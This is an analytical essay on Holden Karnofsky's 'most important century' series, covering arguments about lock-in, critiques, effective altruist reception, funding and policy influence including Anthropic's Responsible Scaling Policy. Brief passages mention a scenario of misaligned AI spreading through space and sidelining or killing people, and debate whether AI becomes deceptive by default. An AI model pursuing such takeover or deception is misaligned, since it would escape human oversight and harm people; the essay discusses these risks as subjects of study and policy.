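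Advanced technology could remove most of these obstacles. Digital people would not have to age or die, and a ruler could make copies of himself to act as guards. A government that controlled the computers could monitor everything its citizens did. It could also program their world to return to an earlier state whenever something important changed, such as who was in power or which religion most people followed. There would also be less left to improve once technology had reached its limits. Karnofsky found this frightening, though he noted that a society could use the same methods to protect human rights permanently.

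To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, a regime would have to keep its risk of collapse below about 1 in 14 million per century, and no government in history has come close to that. Riedel argues in his notes that digital error correction could achieve extreme stability by keeping several copies of anything important and using them to repair one another.

A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a computer keeps seven copies of a constitution, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and once a year restores any copy that disagrees with the majority. The text is lost only if at least four copies become corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that is about 3.5 in 100 billion. Over a billion years, the risk adds up to about 3.5%.

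But the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A flaw in their shared software, an enemy, or a ruler who changed his mind could corrupt every copy at once. Error correction can preserve the text of a constitution almost indefinitely, but it doesn't ensure that whoever holds power will keep obeying it.

Karnofsky added that an open society would keep getting new chances to choose lock-in, while a society that had chosen it might never be able to reverse it. If an open society had a 1% chance per century of making that choice, it would probably do so within about 70 centuries. This suggests that lock-in is likely eventually, but not that it will happen soon. Karnofsky answered that digital people might live through a great deal of history in a few years. They would experience 70 centuries in seven years if they ran at a thousand times our speed.

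Hanson made the most serious objection on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*. A government with perfect control at home can still face rivals abroad, and better technology helps the rivals too. Hanson expected competition to fill the world with beings who spent nearly their whole existence working, because the population would grow until they had to. Karnofsky replied that competition might not last. The first country to develop PASTA might turn a lead of a few months into centuries of scientific progress over the others. The great powers might divide the galaxy between them, or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack.

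Any of these could happen, which is all Karnofsky claimed. But a lead of months could become a lead of centuries only if research were fast and unobstructed, which he admitted he had not shown to be possible, so one weak point partly depends on the other.

Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman supplied much of the missing analysis in "AGI and Lock-In" (2022). They argued that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This considerably strengthens the claim that lock-in is possible, although Riedel and Shulman had already influenced the series and so were not independent judges of it. The argument for a world-governing institution also depends on most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set it up and giving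 it the means to defend itself. Hanson had already raised the question of whether rivals would do that.

Karnofsky argued that the century could be decisive even without lock-in. He described three long-run futures: one in which governments make permanent whatever they choose, one in which competition predictably fills the galaxy with the most productive and aggressive beings, and one that remains free and unpredictable. If all three are possible and this century determines which we get, he thought it could count as the most important century even if the outcome is the free and unpredictable future.

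That fits poorly with his point about open societies. If they tend to fall into lock-in eventually, a free future is secure only if somebody protects it permanently, which is itself a form of lock-in. Without that protection, people in some later century will make the final choice, and that century will have the better claim to be the most important.

Karnofsky's estimate also doesn't match his definition. The 50% is the chance that the new main force will be *able* to create a stable galactic civilisation, but on Cold Takes he wrote that this would be the most important century for all intelligent life if enough of the locking in *happened* during it. He noted that a government that could achieve lock-in might choose not to. The probability of the stronger claim should therefore be lower than his multiplication suggests, unless almost everyone who gains this power uses it before 2100.

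Karnofsky thought the thin treatment of lock-in weakened his argument less than the gap on automation did. Even if nothing is ever locked in, this could still be the last century in which humans as we know them shape what comes next, which would support the claim that it is the most important century for humanity. It would not support the broader claim about all intelligent life in the galaxy. There would also be less urgency without lock-in, because whoever lives later could still correct our mistakes.

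## Reception among effective altruists

New scholars at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, discussed drafts of several posts in Karnofsky's series at one of their first meetings. One of them later recalled being incredulous that such clever people were accepting an unusual worldview because of fairly informal arguments, and in 2023 published a long critique on the Effective Altruism Forum. Another reader found the posts persuasive and became an AI alignment researcher partly as a result.

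### How the series spread

On LessWrong, the moderator Ruby introduced Karnofsky's roadmap by saying it might be "the most compelling extant write-up" of the case that we live in an exceptionally important time. Many forum members would have known the main ideas for years. Karnofsky claimed almost no originality, and named Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the writers who had influenced him.

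Before the series, believers had no single text they could send to someone else. Karnofsky said in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* (2021), that Open Philanthropy was making very big decisions based on a belief that nobody had written down clearly in one place, and that this was driving him crazy. The technical reports didn't solve this problem, because they were dense and it was hard to see how they fitted together. He also thought his colleagues' work was held back by how few people saw the world as they did.

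80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do a lot of good, presented the series to an audience that included many people deciding what to work on. Its article *This could be the most important century* links to every post, the main reports and MacAskill's sceptical essay. The article's priorities are close to Karnofsky's, but where he wanted more people to take the whole picture seriously, it lists "building communities who take this idea seriously" and gives effective altruism as the example.

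The 80,000 Hours article summarises posts that were already summaries, and loses some precision. 80,000 Hours wrote that 2% growth for 10,000 years would require an economy the size of the Earth's in every atom of the galaxy. The correct figure is about 10^16 such economies per atom, since 1.02^10,000 is about 10^86 and the galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms. This mistake is harmless because it understates Karnofsky's point. More misleadingly, after listing automated research, digital people and transformative AI, 80,000 Hours wrote that there is a good case for a better than 50% chance of "these technologies" arriving in our lifetimes, but Karnofsky had made a forecast of that kind only for transformative AI.

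Karnofsky later discussed the thesis for nearly two hours with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By 2023, people were recommending the series to newcomers as a standard introduction to AI safety. This is known partly from the critic who had read the drafts, who said they would be embarrassed to recommend it that way. A reader who welcomed the critique agreed that the series was becoming a foundational introductory text and was surprised that nobody had examined it more rigorously. Neither estimated how many people had read it.

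### Whether the claim is clear enough to test

The critic mainly complained that Karnofsky never said what would make one century more important than another. Karnofsky offered two meanings of "most important century", but each mixes a definition with the reasons for thinking that this century fits it. The first, for example, is that this is the most important century for humanity "due to" a transition in which humans stop being the main force in world events. The critic compared this to calling 4 the most important number because it equals 2 + 2. Without a standard independent of our own century's features, nobody can compare two centuries or show that Karnofsky chose the wrong one.

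The critic also objected to the word "could" in the claim that we could be living in the most important century. Karnofsky gave a probability of 15–30%, but only in a later post and only for the claim being true "in one sense or another". A vague claim can win more agreement than any precise version of it would, because each reader interprets it in the way they find easiest to accept.

This criticism of the writing is fair, but the claim can be repaired by defining a century's importance as the share of the long-run future that the people living in it determine. Karnofsky's thesis is then that people in this century will determine more than people in any other. For this to be true, transformative AI has to arrive, the world it creates has to last, and people's choices have to affect what that world is like. Karnofsky gave probabilities for the arrival of the AI and for the ability to make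 a lasting civilisation, but not for whether anyone could steer the outcome, which is what a reader deciding whether to change careers most needs to know.

Karnofsky had partly anticipated the complaint. In a supplementary post, he said that if he were right about the coming decades but wrong about the "most important century", he would still think the series' general idea was right in an important way. He had chosen the phrase as a wake-up call about how high the stakes seemed. The critic saw this as a way to avoid ever defending the title, pointed out that Karnofsky was still using the phrase in 2023, and suspected a fundraiser's habit of presenting a cause in the most eye-catching terms.

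He gave a rather different account of the title in Patel's interview, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He said he chose it so that people would know he was saying something crazy and would expect him to defend it, because he didn't want to be caught "backpedaling or soft-pedaling". This is hard to reconcile with the supplementary post, which lets him give up the claim in the title and keep the rest. The retreat is reasonable. If this were only the third most important century, people should still prepare for transformative AI, and very little of Karnofsky's advice would change. But in that case his argument doesn't need the ranking in the title, and it mostly doesn't provide one.

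### Strange times as evidence

The critic thought that Karnofsky had also failed to deal with the low starting probability that MacAskill emphasised. Karnofsky had replied by listing ways in which our time is unusual, such as its fast economic growth. The critic accepted that such facts can help, because a claim that is very unlikely in general may be quite likely given something we already know, and then only the second probability matters. But to use this reasoning, Karnofsky needed to show that a century of fast growth is more likely than others to produce transformative AI, and by how much. The critic found only a general suggestion that strange times make strange events more believable.

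Patel raised the same issue when he asked whether the argument depended on our living in a weird time or was simply that something transformative could happen. Karnofsky answered that his central claim was about AI, and that he included the passages on how odd our era is for people who found the story too crazy to believe, as he once had. If the era is already extraordinary, he said, accepting the claim about AI requires only "a moderate quantitative update".

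This explains the purpose of the passages but not how large the update should be. Davidson's starting probabilities were a better answer because they don't depend on our era being special.

The critic added that if nobody can predict when transformative AI will arrive, it may come much later than forecast as well as sooner, so Karnofsky needed strong arguments that it would not come late. This objection holds against his general appeal to strange times, but he also argued against a late arrival by using Bio Anchors to put a rough upper limit on the date.

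Karnofsky's tone bothered the critic as much as his logic. Calling his own thesis "wild", like opening with "this may sound crazy, but", disarms readers' scepticism before the argument begins, and it also makes the thesis exciting. The critic worried that idealistic young people who had come to effective altruism looking for purpose would want to believe they were living at the decisive moment in history, and would enjoy belonging to a group that had noticed what other clever people had missed.

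In a note to the roadmap, Karnofsky explained that he used "wild" for a claim that would matter so much, if true, that it is hard to believe. He preferred it to "crazy" and "wacky", which have other connotations, though he used "wacky" himself on the summary page. Admitting that a claim sounds strange is honest, and it may reassure readers who had already noticed. But Karnofsky uses "wild" so often in the series that it becomes part of the appeal rather than an admission.

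### Whether later centuries could matter more

In July 2022, another reader's essay for a blogging prize objected to the title on different grounds. It argued that every century since the Enlightenment has been the most important so far, and that Karnofsky had given no reason to expect this to stop. Calling ours the most important of *all* time implies that no later generation will face a bigger choice, a claim the essay treated as prophecy rather than prediction. It also argued that people have always needed to be vigilant and always will.

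In parts of the essay, the author misread the series. The author thought Karnofsky was ruling out a wilder future because he couldn't imagine one, but Karnofsky expected the future to be far wilder. The author also wrote that the most important century must by definition be the worst one, which doesn't follow.

In the comments, one reader suggested dropping the words "most important". This reader took Karnofsky to mean that humanity is passing through a short and dangerous bottleneck, after which it will be much safer. This reading removes most of the apparent disagreement, but the reader conceded that it takes a leap to predict that no comparable danger will arise in the trillions of years that follow.

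The essay is weaker than the 2023 critique, but its main question is about the assumption of lock-in, one of the least supported steps in the argument.

Readers downvoted an amateur's essay criticizing Karnofsky's argument. But one reader upvoted it despite finding Karnofsky more convincing, and asked others to explain what was wrong with such posts instead of silently downvoting them. The reader argued that it was unfair to hold an amateur to Karnofsky's standard, because Karnofsky had been thinking about these subjects full-time and could send drafts to colleagues who did the same.

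### Long chains of plausible steps

The 2023 critic deliberately did not list factual errors. They thought the argument was so disorganised that an opponent would first have to write a clearer version and then attack that version. They defended this decision with a point from "But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?", a blog post by the economist Philip Trammell, a reviewer of Davidson's growth report.

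Trammell considered a conclusion that depends on a long series of fuzzy inferences, each of which seems plausible. Most people who try to follow the argument will reject some step and lose interest, but they will not all reject the same one. Those who reach the end will notice that nearly everyone who knows the whole argument believes it, and that whichever step a sceptic rejects, almost everyone who has studied that step disagrees with the sceptic. This makes believers feel very secure, even if most of the people who started the argument have given up on it.

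Some numbers make the effect clearer. Suppose an argument has ten steps, as in the outline of Karnofsky's given earlier, and that one person in ten drops out at each step. The share who accept the conclusion is:

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

About 65% of the people who began the argument are now sceptics, even though 90% of those who reached each step accept it, and 90% of those who reached the last step believe the conclusion. A believer can therefore truthfully tell each sceptic that nine out of ten informed people disagree with them.

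Trammell concluded that believers should give some weight to widespread disagreement even when they think they can answer each objection, because it is evidence about an argument's merit when many sensible people don't bother to engage with it.

How informative the dissent is depends on why people drop out. If one in ten rejects each step because it has about a one in ten chance of being false, the conclusion has only about a 35% chance of being true, assuming the steps are independent. If all ten steps are true and people drop out because they are tired or misunderstand something, the dissent shows only that people often fail to follow long arguments to the end. The 90% majority at each step does not necessarily favour the second explanation, because only people who have accepted the first eight steps consider the ninth, so each majority comes from a group already inclined to agree.

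A critic pointed out in 2023 that details such as digital people and a galaxy-wide civilisation make a story feel more convincing, although every added detail makes it less likely to be true in full. This criticism applies less to Karnofsky's published numbers than to his prose. He could put the chance of a stable galactic civilisation at about one in six and still expect most people to disagree with the whole story. The problem is greater for readers who accept the whole picture.

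The critic also argued that, in effective altruist research generally, good criticism of vague work takes so much effort that people who find the work unconvincing usually ignore it. The authors and their followers may then take the silence to mean that nobody has found a serious flaw. If this is right, it undermines Karnofsky's hope that publicity would draw out his critics, because a sceptic would still need months to write a good reply.

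### Paying for counterarguments

Two funders tried to address that problem by offering money. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced an AI Worldview Prize with awards of $15,000 to $1.5 million. It wanted outsiders to scrutinise its assumptions about AI, and the largest awards were for work that changed its probabilities by a set amount.

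In announcing its prizes, the Future Fund recommended Karnofsky's series as further reading on the problems, along with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Carlsmith's report. It also listed the series among past works that would have merited a prize. The fund offered $200,000 for the best critique of its position, whether or not the critique changed that position, and cited a 2012 critique by Karnofsky as one of several earlier examples that might have qualified.

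This is good evidence that the series had become a standard reference for a major funder within a year of its completion. The evidence is not fully independent, though, because Nick Beckstead, who ran the Future Fund, had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky credited Beckstead's analyses in the acknowledgements.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, six weeks before entries to the Future Fund's contest were due. Ten days later, Jason Schukraft of Open Philanthropy announced a replacement in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2022). The new contest was much smaller, with $225,000 for six prizes, and Open Philanthropy (2023) hoped that people who had started work for the earlier contest would now finish it. Open Philanthropy asked about artificial general intelligence but let entrants use a related concept instead. Karnofsky's term "PASTA" was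 by then familiar enough for his own organisation to give it as an example without explaining it.

Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest drew 135 entries. Most of the six winners gave reasons to worry less about AI (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared one of the two first prizes for arguing that investors do not expect advanced AI within 30 years. If investors thought AI would soon make them rich or kill them, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates would be higher. David Wheaton argued that AI has less than a 1% chance of becoming deceptive by default, which directly challenges Cotra's worries about Schemers. Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe.

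Only the essay on markets was mainly about when the AI would arrive. The other five were about how dangerous it would be, and none was about digital people, lock-in or the ranking of centuries. This is partly because the contest covered only timing and catastrophic risk. Even so, sceptics who had an incentive to write did not test the most speculative parts of Karnofsky's thesis.

The judges did not endorse everything in the winning entries, and Schukraft could easily imagine another panel choosing different winners. When a reader asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, the reply was that the entries had not collectively moved the judges "a ton".

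Schukraft separately awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated existential risks. He called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. Most of the superforecasters had heard the case for alarm and still considered the risk low. Treating that disagreement as important in itself is close to what Trammell had recommended. Open Philanthropy hadn't specifically funded the tournament, but two months after it ended it recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

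### What readers said about themselves

One reviewer on LessWrong described how the series changed their mind about AI. They had thought that AI was a long way off and would be about as important as other technologies. After reading the posts, they expected it to be transformative and to arrive within a few decades, and they decided to work on alignment. They had found the series through Karnofsky's interview on Ezra Klein's podcast, before they had read LessWrong, and guessed that many other listeners had reacted similarly.

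This is stronger evidence than general praise because the reviewer describes their views before and after and says where they came across the posts. But it is one person's account, on a website where unmoved readers have little reason to leave a review, and the reviewer says the posts were only part of the reason for the change.

The 2023 critic is in some ways a better witness, because they thought the influence was bad and had no reason to exaggerate the merits of the series. They described colleagues at Oxford who seemed to be "totally buying into" its worldview. But these colleagues had already chosen to join an institute that studied the future of humanity, so many of them probably believed much of it before they read the drafts.

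### Surveys before and after the series

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, regularly surveys effective altruists about which causes they think deserve the most resources. Its surveys show a large shift towards AI risk that began well before 2021. *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of these, 54% (about 23% of all respondents) had moved towards the long-term future and the prevention of catastrophes. By 2019, two years before Karnofsky published his series, this group had already made the kind of move he wanted.

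The next three surveys put AI risk steadily higher.

| Survey | Developments around that time | Standing of AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3; Cotra's draft report | Behind global poverty, about level with research on how to choose causes |
| 2022 | Karnofsky's series; MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*; the war in Ukraine; ChatGPT | Close to global poverty, with biosecurity just behind |
| 2024 | Much more capable language models; the aftermath of FTX's collapse | Level with global health and poverty; 35% call it the top priority |

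*EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), which covers the 2022 results, describes the rise in AI's rating between 2019 and 2022 as steady. If the series had changed very many minds, the rise might have sped up after 2021. The lack of an obvious acceleration is mild evidence against a very large effect, but a moderate effect could easily fail to show up in the surveys. Respondents rate each cause from 1 to 5. If the series had persuaded one in ten of them to raise their rating of AI by one point, the average would have risen by only 0.1.

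The timing of the surveys makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the series. There was no survey in 2021, and *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's popular book on longtermism, came out in August 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, in the middle of that year's survey. Any change between 2020 and 2022 could be due to the series, the book, excitement about language models or several other things.

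Changes in who answers the survey could also produce the trend. People who disagree with the movement's focus on AI may leave it, and people who already worry about AI may join. Highly engaged respondents rate AI much higher than less engaged respondents do, but this could be because involvement persuades people or because the unpersuaded leave.

Animal welfare's rating has also risen steadily since 2015, though Karnofsky's series made no case for it, so a cause can rise for years in these surveys without a well-known series of blog posts behind it. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss) reports that AI and animal welfare were the only causes to gain since 2022, while biosecurity and several others fell. AI's rise over those two years therefore probably doesn't just reflect a growing interest in preventing disasters in general. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT and the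 models that followed it, since the series was already old by then.

The surveys also covered some of the ideas behind the series. In 2022, 46% of respondents agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. Pedersen and Moss report that average agreement had fallen very slightly by 2024, while AI's rating continued to rise. The most likely reason is that more people had come to fear AI for their own and their families' sake, which doesn't require an argument about billions of years. People who accept that argument still tend to rate AI higher than those who don't.

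Effective altruists were less receptive to the idea of digital people. In 2022, only 27% agreed that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital or other non-biological minds, and 43% disagreed, though agreement rose slightly by 2024. The statement is stronger than anything Karnofsky needed for his argument. Still, they were evidently much more willing to accept his conclusion that AI deserves attention than the picture of the future he used to support it.

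Karnofsky's own history suggests how hard it would be to divide the credit. Patel reminded him of a 2014 conversation in which Karnofsky said he could see how to do good in Africa but not how to help the far future, and asked what had changed. Karnofsky attributed more than half of the change to thinking more about the subject and learning what people could do about it, and nearly all the rest to progress in AI since then. A reader who became worried in 2022 might likewise have been influenced by the series, by GPT-3 and by the technical reports, which both 80,000 Hours and the Future Fund recommended alongside the series. Such a reader might not know which had made the difference, and asking them to rank causes won't show which it was.

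### Open Philanthropy's grants

Spending by Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, is another possible measure, but it shows no clear jump after 2021. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (2022), an analysis of 107 grants, finds that a straight line fitted to annual totals for 2015 to 2021 rises by about $9 million a year. With only seven annual totals, though, a slope at least that far from zero would occur by chance about one time in nine if there were no underlying trend. One large grant can dominate a year's total, such as the $30 million given to OpenAI long before the series, and Open Philanthropy often commits several years' money at once.

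Extending the line gives roughly $80 million for 2023. A later count of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants came to about $46 million for that year, although the two totals may not include the same kinds of grant. Open Philanthropy had nearly doubled its annual giving in two years, to more than $750 million. On these figures, AI safety received about 6% of its giving in 2023, compared with about 12% of its total giving since 2017.

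That is a surprisingly small share for an organisation whose co-chief executive thought this might well be the most important century. It doesn't show that he had failed to persuade his colleagues, because the total leaves out spending on the effective altruist community, which supplies many of the people who work on AI safety, and because a funder can only support as many good projects as it can find.

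A large jump in grants would not have been strong evidence of the series' influence either, because Open Philanthropy was already acting on the hypothesis when Karnofsky wrote the posts. The people who approved the grants had discussed these ideas for years and had commissioned the reports themselves, so they probably did not need the posts to convince them.

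## What reached policy audiences

There is little evidence that officials and legislators read the series, which ended without a policy proposal. It could have told them something new, since most of them, unlike Open Philanthropy's staff, had not spent years discussing these ideas. Karnofsky's concerns reached policymakers mainly through people and institutions that Open Philanthropy funded, and through the policy work he took up after 2021.

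### What Karnofsky asked for

In "How to Make the Best of the Most Important Century?", Karnofsky ranked four ways in which humans might give way to something else as the main force in world events. From worst to best, they are:

1. Misaligned AI spreads through space in pursuit of its own aims, and sidelines people or kills them.
2. People keep control of their AI, but rival countries rush to multiply and expand before the others can. This could lead to war, or leave one person and his copies ruling much of the galaxy.
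3. Countries negotiate in advance, for example over how many digital people each may create and where.
4. The world puts off every irreversible step for what the philosopher Toby Ord calls a "Long Reflection", in which people decide together what kind of future they want.

The ranking supports the caution view, because the two better outcomes both require time and trust. Karnofsky's suggestions on Cold Takes were nearly the opposite of what someone who took the competition view would do. He suggested holding meetings about AI modeled on the Pugwash conferences, which aim to reduce the risk of war. He also suggested pushing back against hawkish foreign policy and discouraging governments and investors from spending heavily on AI research.

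He thought the choice depended on questions nobody could yet answer, above all how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, haste could be fatal. If it is easy, whoever builds the AI first will probably be able to use it as they like, and it matters a great deal who that is. Karnofsky found it hard to say whether even starting a new AI lab made a good outcome more likely. (His wife had co-founded one that year.)

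The most concrete of the robustly helpful actions outlined earlier was alignment research, such as training AI to summarise texts the way people want, or working out how a network reaches its answers. The vaguest was helping governments become "nicer". Karnofsky didn't think money could do much yet, and wrote that nobody could relax even after sending $1 trillion to the right place. He thought the world lacked people who expected AI to bring extreme change, took misalignment seriously and wanted the best outcome for everyone. He particularly wanted such people to work in AI labs and governments.

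Spreading the series' claims about AI is riskier than Karnofsky suggested, because people can accept one without the others. Someone who is convinced that AI will transform the world but doubts that it will be misaligned has a strong reason to race to build it first.

"Call to Vigilance" followed on Cold Takes the next day. Karnofsky wrote that someone who thinks they have found a billion-dollar company feels excited, whereas the most important century made him feel slightly sick and want to sit down and think. He advised readers to learn about AI, science, policy or national security, move their careers closer to these subjects, and meet other interested people.

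Karnofsky was consistent in not campaigning for specific policies, since a campaign would be reckless if many of the available actions might do harm. But this left sympathetic officials with no bill to support or programme to fund, which is probably one reason it is hard to find traces of the series in policy.

### Direct traces

The clearest direct traces of the series are in the general media. Three weeks after the last post, Ezra Klein interviewed Karnofsky for his *New York Times* podcast, and the newspaper published the conversation as *Transcript: Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (2021). An abstract of the interview includes the claim about the century. But the newspaper called the episode "How to Do the Most Good" and described it as about the ethics of charitable giving, so many listeners would have come for advice on donations. In March 2023, Vox covered Karnofsky's views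 in an article about whether society can adjust to the speed of AI.

Neither the podcast nor the magazine article shows that an official read the posts or changed a policy because of them, so a claim that the series influenced governments needs better evidence. Counting citations would not settle the question, because an official persuaded by a blog post about galactic civilisation would have good reasons not to cite it.

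The series may have a stronger link to policy through Open Philanthropy's grants. In the introduction to its interview about the series, 80,000 Hours said Karnofsky hoped to explain part of the worldview behind Open Philanthropy's grants for the long-term future. Some of those grants paid for people and research in Washington.

### Fellows and think tanks

Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship let people interested in AI and biotechnology work full-time in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first group in January 2022, four months after the series ended. It supported 15 fellows that year, an average of about $190,000 each. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new non-profit, then took over the programme.

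These placements became controversial in October 2023, when *Politico* published an investigation by Bordelon (2023), *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead his work on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other current or former fellows worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing scheme for advanced AI, and at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such fellows' salaries.

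The fellowships were a small part of the spending. The article lists much larger grants to think tanks and research groups.

| Recipient | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Before its launch in 2019 | $55 million |
| The same centre | 2021 | $42 million |
| First fellowship group | 2022 | Nearly $3 million |
| Center for AI Safety | Late 2022 | $5.2 million |
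| RAND, for research on AI risk | April 2023 | $5.5 million |
| RAND, for research on biosecurity | May 2023 | $10 million |

Open Philanthropy made the largest of these grants about two years before Karnofsky published the series, so the grant can't have resulted from the posts. Both the posts and the grants came from the same beliefs.

The best evidence that the concerns reached a legislator comes from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND. He sent a plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. In September 2023 he testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, especially in connection with biological weapons. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney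 was reacting to a much narrower argument than Karnofsky's, since people can worry about AI and biological weapons without believing in digital people or thinking this century more important than the next.

Critics thought Open Philanthropy's money gave these concerns an unfair advantage. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that legislators would neglect harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. She also argued that only a few companies could cope with licensing, so it would entrench firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said that fellows had a conflict of interest if they helped write laws that could affect their funder's interests. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, complained that legislators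 might not know who was behind the advice they were getting.

Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Bordelon that the organization had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He said that many of its grantees in AI policy did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe, and denied that money motivated its staff or funders. He argued that licensing rules for the most advanced models would burden large companies but not smaller ones. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or screen for beliefs about long-term AI risk.

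The reply on screening is only partly convincing. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. People who apply to study catastrophic risks are more likely than most to think them serious, even though being interested in a subject doesn't require holding a particular opinion about it.

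The theory that the network served AI companies also has problems, because companies with ties to the same funder disagreed about licensing, the policy that was supposed to benefit them both. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to adopt it, but in June 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

The narrower criticism is harder to answer, because argument alone would not have put 15 people in policy jobs, and in Bordelon's account those working on present-day harms had no funder of similar size. Money helps to explain why a senator heard the testimony, though not why he found it frightening. Even supporters of the fellowships attributed much of their influence to Washington's shortage of staff who understand technology.

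Bordelon devotes only one sentence to London, claiming that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. He names no officials or grants there, so the claim is much less well supported than the one about Washington.

Both sides in the dispute called catastrophic risks "long-term", which Karnofsky considered a mistake. In *Cold Takes on AI*, his guide to his AI posts, he wrote that the central point of the series was that the long-run future could come much sooner than people imagine, so the stranger risks might need attention now. Two years after the series ended, the critics in Washington either had not heard this point or were not convinced by it.

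### Karnofsky's move into policy

Karnofsky's advice became more practical in early 2023. The podcast listing on Chartable shows three posts in under four weeks: one for people with an audience, one about jobs that could help, and one about how AI companies could increase or reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. He also wrote a post about governments and discussed their role in a later interview with 80,000 Hours. After that he mostly stopped blogging. The *Cold Takes* entry on ooh.directory lists one post for 2024, in which he pointed readers to job openings and said the blog was no longer a priority.

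In February 2023 Karnofsky announced a leave of absence from running Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety, and in July he stepped down as co-chief executive to become its director of AI strategy. In April 2024 he left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank in Washington. According to Berger's *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (2024), he planned to study which AI abilities might make a catastrophe more likely, how to spot early signs of them, and what protections they would require.

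His main paper there was *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In such a commitment, a company promises that *if* its AI gains a certain dangerous ability, *then* certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay the AI if they aren't ready. For example, a company might promise strong protection against theft for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

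The idea resembles the call to vigilance because it asks people to prepare now and take burdensome action only when a particular sign appears. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2100 can also agree on the same promise, since the second person expects it to impose no burden for decades. In a 2023 post, Karnofsky said he was excited about such policies partly because people who disagreed with his estimates of the risk could support them too.

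It is hard to credit the series with Karnofsky's later policy work. He already held his beliefs about AI when he wrote the posts, and he would very probably have gone into that work without writing them. The proposal he chose also doesn't depend on the series' thesis.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In 2023, Karnofsky worked with METR to develop and promote Responsible Scaling Policies, in which AI developers state what safeguards they need before training or releasing more capable models. He describes his aims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He hoped that companies would hurry to meet their own published standards to avoid embarrassment, that regulators could later turn the best practices into rules, and that people would come to agree about the risks. He says a voluntary pause in AI development was never a main aim.

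Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund wrote that these policies served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This is by far the strongest link between Karnofsky and legislation, but it runs through METR, a dozen companies and three legislatures, so his share of the credit is impossible to measure.

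Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025. He then led the policy's rewrite and took "significant responsibility" for its biggest change. In earlier versions, Anthropic said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. Anthropic dropped that language in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

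It also separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections. Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its models is now only a recommendation for the industry. In return, Anthropic promises a public assessment of its models' risks every three to six months and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of nonbinding goals.

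Karnofsky thought the old policy had made Anthropic's models more resistant to people trying to trick them into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because a written commitment made busy departments cooperate. But the policy might also have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed thieves within about two years, and he saw no way to do that unless the company paused, perhaps for years. He also thought the policy distorted staff's judgement, because concluding that a model had become dangerous would trigger requirements the company could not meet.

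His other objection concerns the "if" in an if-then commitment. He had imagined a single line that everyone would see a company cross, and Anthropic's experience convinced him that he was wrong. In May 2025 the company strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The call to vigilance has the same problem, because readers waiting to act "when the time comes" may never reach a moment when people agree that it has come.

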